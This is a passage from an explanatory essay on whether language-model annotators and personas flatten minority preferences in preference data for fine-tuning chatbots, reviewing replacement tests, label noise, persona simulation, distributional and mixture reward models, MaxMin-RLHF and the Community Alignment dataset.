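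The method's rules can lower a conversation's safety rating but never raise it, so it would miss the opinions of a group that accepts something the majority considers harmful, such as frank advice about drugs. Some disagreement also came from raters who misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had said, when they were supposed to judge the chatbot's replies. A faithful simulated annotator should reproduce the disagreement over the flat-Earth reply, but it doesn't need to reproduce that mistake.

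### Whose labels do models match?

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found that language models' labels did not consistently match majority groups' labels more often than minority groups' labels. They compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with individual people's labels on four datasets about toxic, offensive or polite language. The models labelled the texts without personas.

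The models agreed slightly more often with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. The probability of agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.55 across groups. Disagreement among humans about a text was by far the strongest predictor of a mismatch between model and annotator. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. Their conclusion is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that identity made little difference in annotation tasks.

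The result is reassuring about demographic bias, but people with a minority preference need not belong to a demographic minority. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women consider a joke acceptable. A simulated annotator that always accepts such jokes will match 60% of each group and show no gender bias, but it will never match the other 40%. As opinion becomes more divided, even the most popular label matches fewer people. The researchers also merged all non-white annotators into one group, so opposite differences for, say, Black and Asian annotators could have cancelled out.

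### A replacement test that faithful minority annotators fail

Before replacing human annotators with a model, a developer can test whether the model's labels are consistent with theirs. The usual tests reward agreement, which puts minority preferences at a disadvantage. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) develops such a test and examines this weakness.

Their test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. The model passes if the following quantity is reliably above zero:

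agreement with the model − human agreement + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The last term allows a small loss of agreement, and allows more when people disagree more.

In a simulation, the researchers divided human annotators into a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct label for every item. The splits ranged from nine people and one to five and five. An artificial annotator that followed the larger group and ignored the smaller one passed at high rates. An annotator that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the other group was much larger, even if it made fewer mistakes than the people did. The difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

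Arithmetic explains this result. Suppose a large pool of people splits 60/40 on an item. Two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An annotator that always sides with the majority agrees with 60% of people, which raises agreement, while one that sides with the minority agrees with only 40%, which lowers it. An annotator that never represents the minority therefore scores higher on the test than a typical person.

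Omar and colleagues designed the test to check whether a model preserves the judgment annotators share, and they warn against using it to check whether a model represents different perspectives. To check that, they propose running the test separately within each demographic group. On DICES-350, four models passed when tested against the whole panel, but only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one also failed in two other groups.

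This is weak evidence of bias against Latinx annotators, because there were only 22 of them, the models failed narrowly, and running 13 tests on each model makes a chance failure more likely. Testing by group also can't protect the preferences of a minority within a group, such as the 40% of women who object to a joke that most women accept.

Another variant fails any model that raises agreement too much, which an annotator that always sided with the majority would do. It needs no group labels, but it needs many more items. In a simulation with 300 items, an annotator exactly as accurate as the human annotators passed only 52% of the time.

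With real data and the default prompt, models passed the original test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of those 71, the model raised average agreement. Some models may have done so by making fewer mistakes, which is an improvement, and others by siding with the majority on contested items, but the test results don't show which. The choice of model also affects how uniform the labels become. On MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

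### Adding noise to simulated labels

Researchers recognized early that simulated annotators were too consistent. In 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford University released AlpacaFarm, a system for testing preference fine-tuning without paying human raters. It used 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and it reversed a quarter of their training labels at random. The researchers wanted to reproduce a problem that occurs with human labels, where a chatbot's reward keeps rising after people start to like its answers less. A single, consistent GPT-4 annotator did not reproduce this problem.

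Noise suited that purpose, but it can't restore a minority's preferences. If annotators choose A with probability p and the software reverses a share f of their labels, the share for A becomes

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f

No single rate of label reversal suits every comparison, just as no single temperature does. Reversing 37.5% of the labels would turn the 90/10 split in the earlier example into the correct 60/40, but it would also turn unanimous rejection of a dangerous answer into 37.5% support for it.

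Noise also fails to preserve the connections between a person's choices, just as the coin tosses failed to preserve the connection between tenants' opinions on rent caps and empty homes. A reward model trained on such labels could learn how many people prefer faith-based answers after a death and how many prefer them during an illness, but not that these are the same people.

Disagreement among human annotators is often not random. According to Xu and colleagues, *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Michael Zhang and others, found disagreement in more than 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation errors. Researchers attribute more of the disagreement in HH-RLHF to error, so the proportion probably depends on the dataset. Omar and colleagues point out that varied labels don't by themselves show whether the variation comes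 from a minority view or from noise.

Adding label noise would also do little to preserve the minority preference under standard tuning. Reversing a quarter of the labels, as AlpacaFarm did, changes a 90/10 split to 70/30. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model would still give the majority answer 99.98% of the time.

### Giving simulated annotators personas

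Personas can make disagreement more systematic than random noise would. For PERSONA, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) created 1,586 fictional people based on US census data and had a language model judge answers from their points of view, which produced 317,200 preference pairs. A persona who values faith, for example, could consistently prefer faith-based answers.

But even when simulated annotators disagree consistently, they may not disagree the way real people do. Suppose half a population is religious, and 60% of religious people and 20% of secular people prefer the faith-based answer. Overall support is 40%. If every religious persona chooses the faith-based answer and every secular persona rejects it, support rises to 50%. The simulated labels look slightly more divided than the human ones, but they leave out the 40% of religious people who prefer the secular answer and the 20%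 of secular people who prefer the faith-based one.

A chatbot that used these labels to tailor its answers would give the wrong answer to 40% of religious users and 20% of secular users, or 30% of all users. Always giving the secular answer would be wrong for 40% of all users. Personas could therefore reduce a chatbot's overall error rate while still flattening the differences within each group.

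This kind of error is likely because people's backgrounds only weakly predict their labels. Brown and colleagues cite Hu and Collier (2024) as finding that persona information accounts for less than 10% of the variance in annotations. Simulated survey respondents' answers depend much more on their personas than people's answers depend on their backgrounds, and the same may well be true of simulated annotators' labels. Noise restores only disagreement, while personas may restore some real minority preferences, but identifying those preferences requires a comparison with people's own choices.

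### Reward models that keep disagreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep minority preferences after labelling. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's choices, so that developers can train reward models that represent disagreement. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A faith-based answer might receive high scores from some people and low scores from others, and the developer could see from the wide range that it is contested. If simulated annotators nearly always agree, the range will be too narrow to show the disagreement.

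A mixture reward model assumes that there are several groups with different preferences. With two groups,

P(A preferred) = w × P₁ + (1 − w) × P₂

where w is the size of the first group, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that members of each group prefer A. A single comparison can't identify the groups. A 60/40 split could mean that 60% of people always prefer A and 40% never do, or that everyone leans slightly towards A. To distinguish these cases, developers need several choices from each person. In the first case, someone who chose the faith-based answer once would choose it again in a similar comparison. In the second, they would do so only 40% of the time.

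MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, is designed to make the model as good as possible for the group it serves worst. Suppose two groups prefer different answers, and each gains 1 point from its preferred answer and nothing from the other. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy under this objective gives each answer half the time, whether the groups make up 60% and 40% of annotators or 90% and 10%.

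This method would therefore still work if simulated annotators understated the size of a minority, whereas a method that reproduces the split in the labels would repeat the error. But it can't protect a minority whose preferences never appear in the labels. And if caricatured personas introduce an invented preference, the method would give it as much influence as the majority's real one.

### Human comparisons in Community Alignment

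Zhang and colleagues used their more varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries they had surveyed. At least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 prompts. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, which provides the repeated choices needed for mixture reward models. Annotators explained 44% of the choices, which could help separate real preferences from mistakes.

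The dataset is a limited record of minority preferences. Ten people give only a rough estimate for one prompt, with a margin of error of about 30 points for a 60/40 split. These errors average out over many prompts. The annotators were paid workers on a labelling platform, and only 2,215 of them are in the subsets balanced for age, gender and ethnicity. A language model wrote the candidates, so people could choose only among views it had expressed.

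### Tracing a preference to a deployed model

The studies described here show that candidate answers can omit the ones some people prefer, that models predict disagreement poorly, and that a common kind of test favours annotators who side with the majority. None of the studies follows a minority preference from simulated labels to a deployed model, so the claim that these losses reach users depends on the mathematics of preference fine-tuning. Real training may weaken or strengthen the effect.

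Researchers could test much of this path with Community Alignment. They could get simulated annotators to judge the same candidate responses as the human annotators, then train two otherwise identical models, one on each set of labels. People who had chosen minority answers would compare the two models' replies to new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. The researchers would need to run the experiment both with standard tuning and with a method that preserves disagreement. Judging by the example of the grieving user, the difference between the models should be small in the first case and large in the second.
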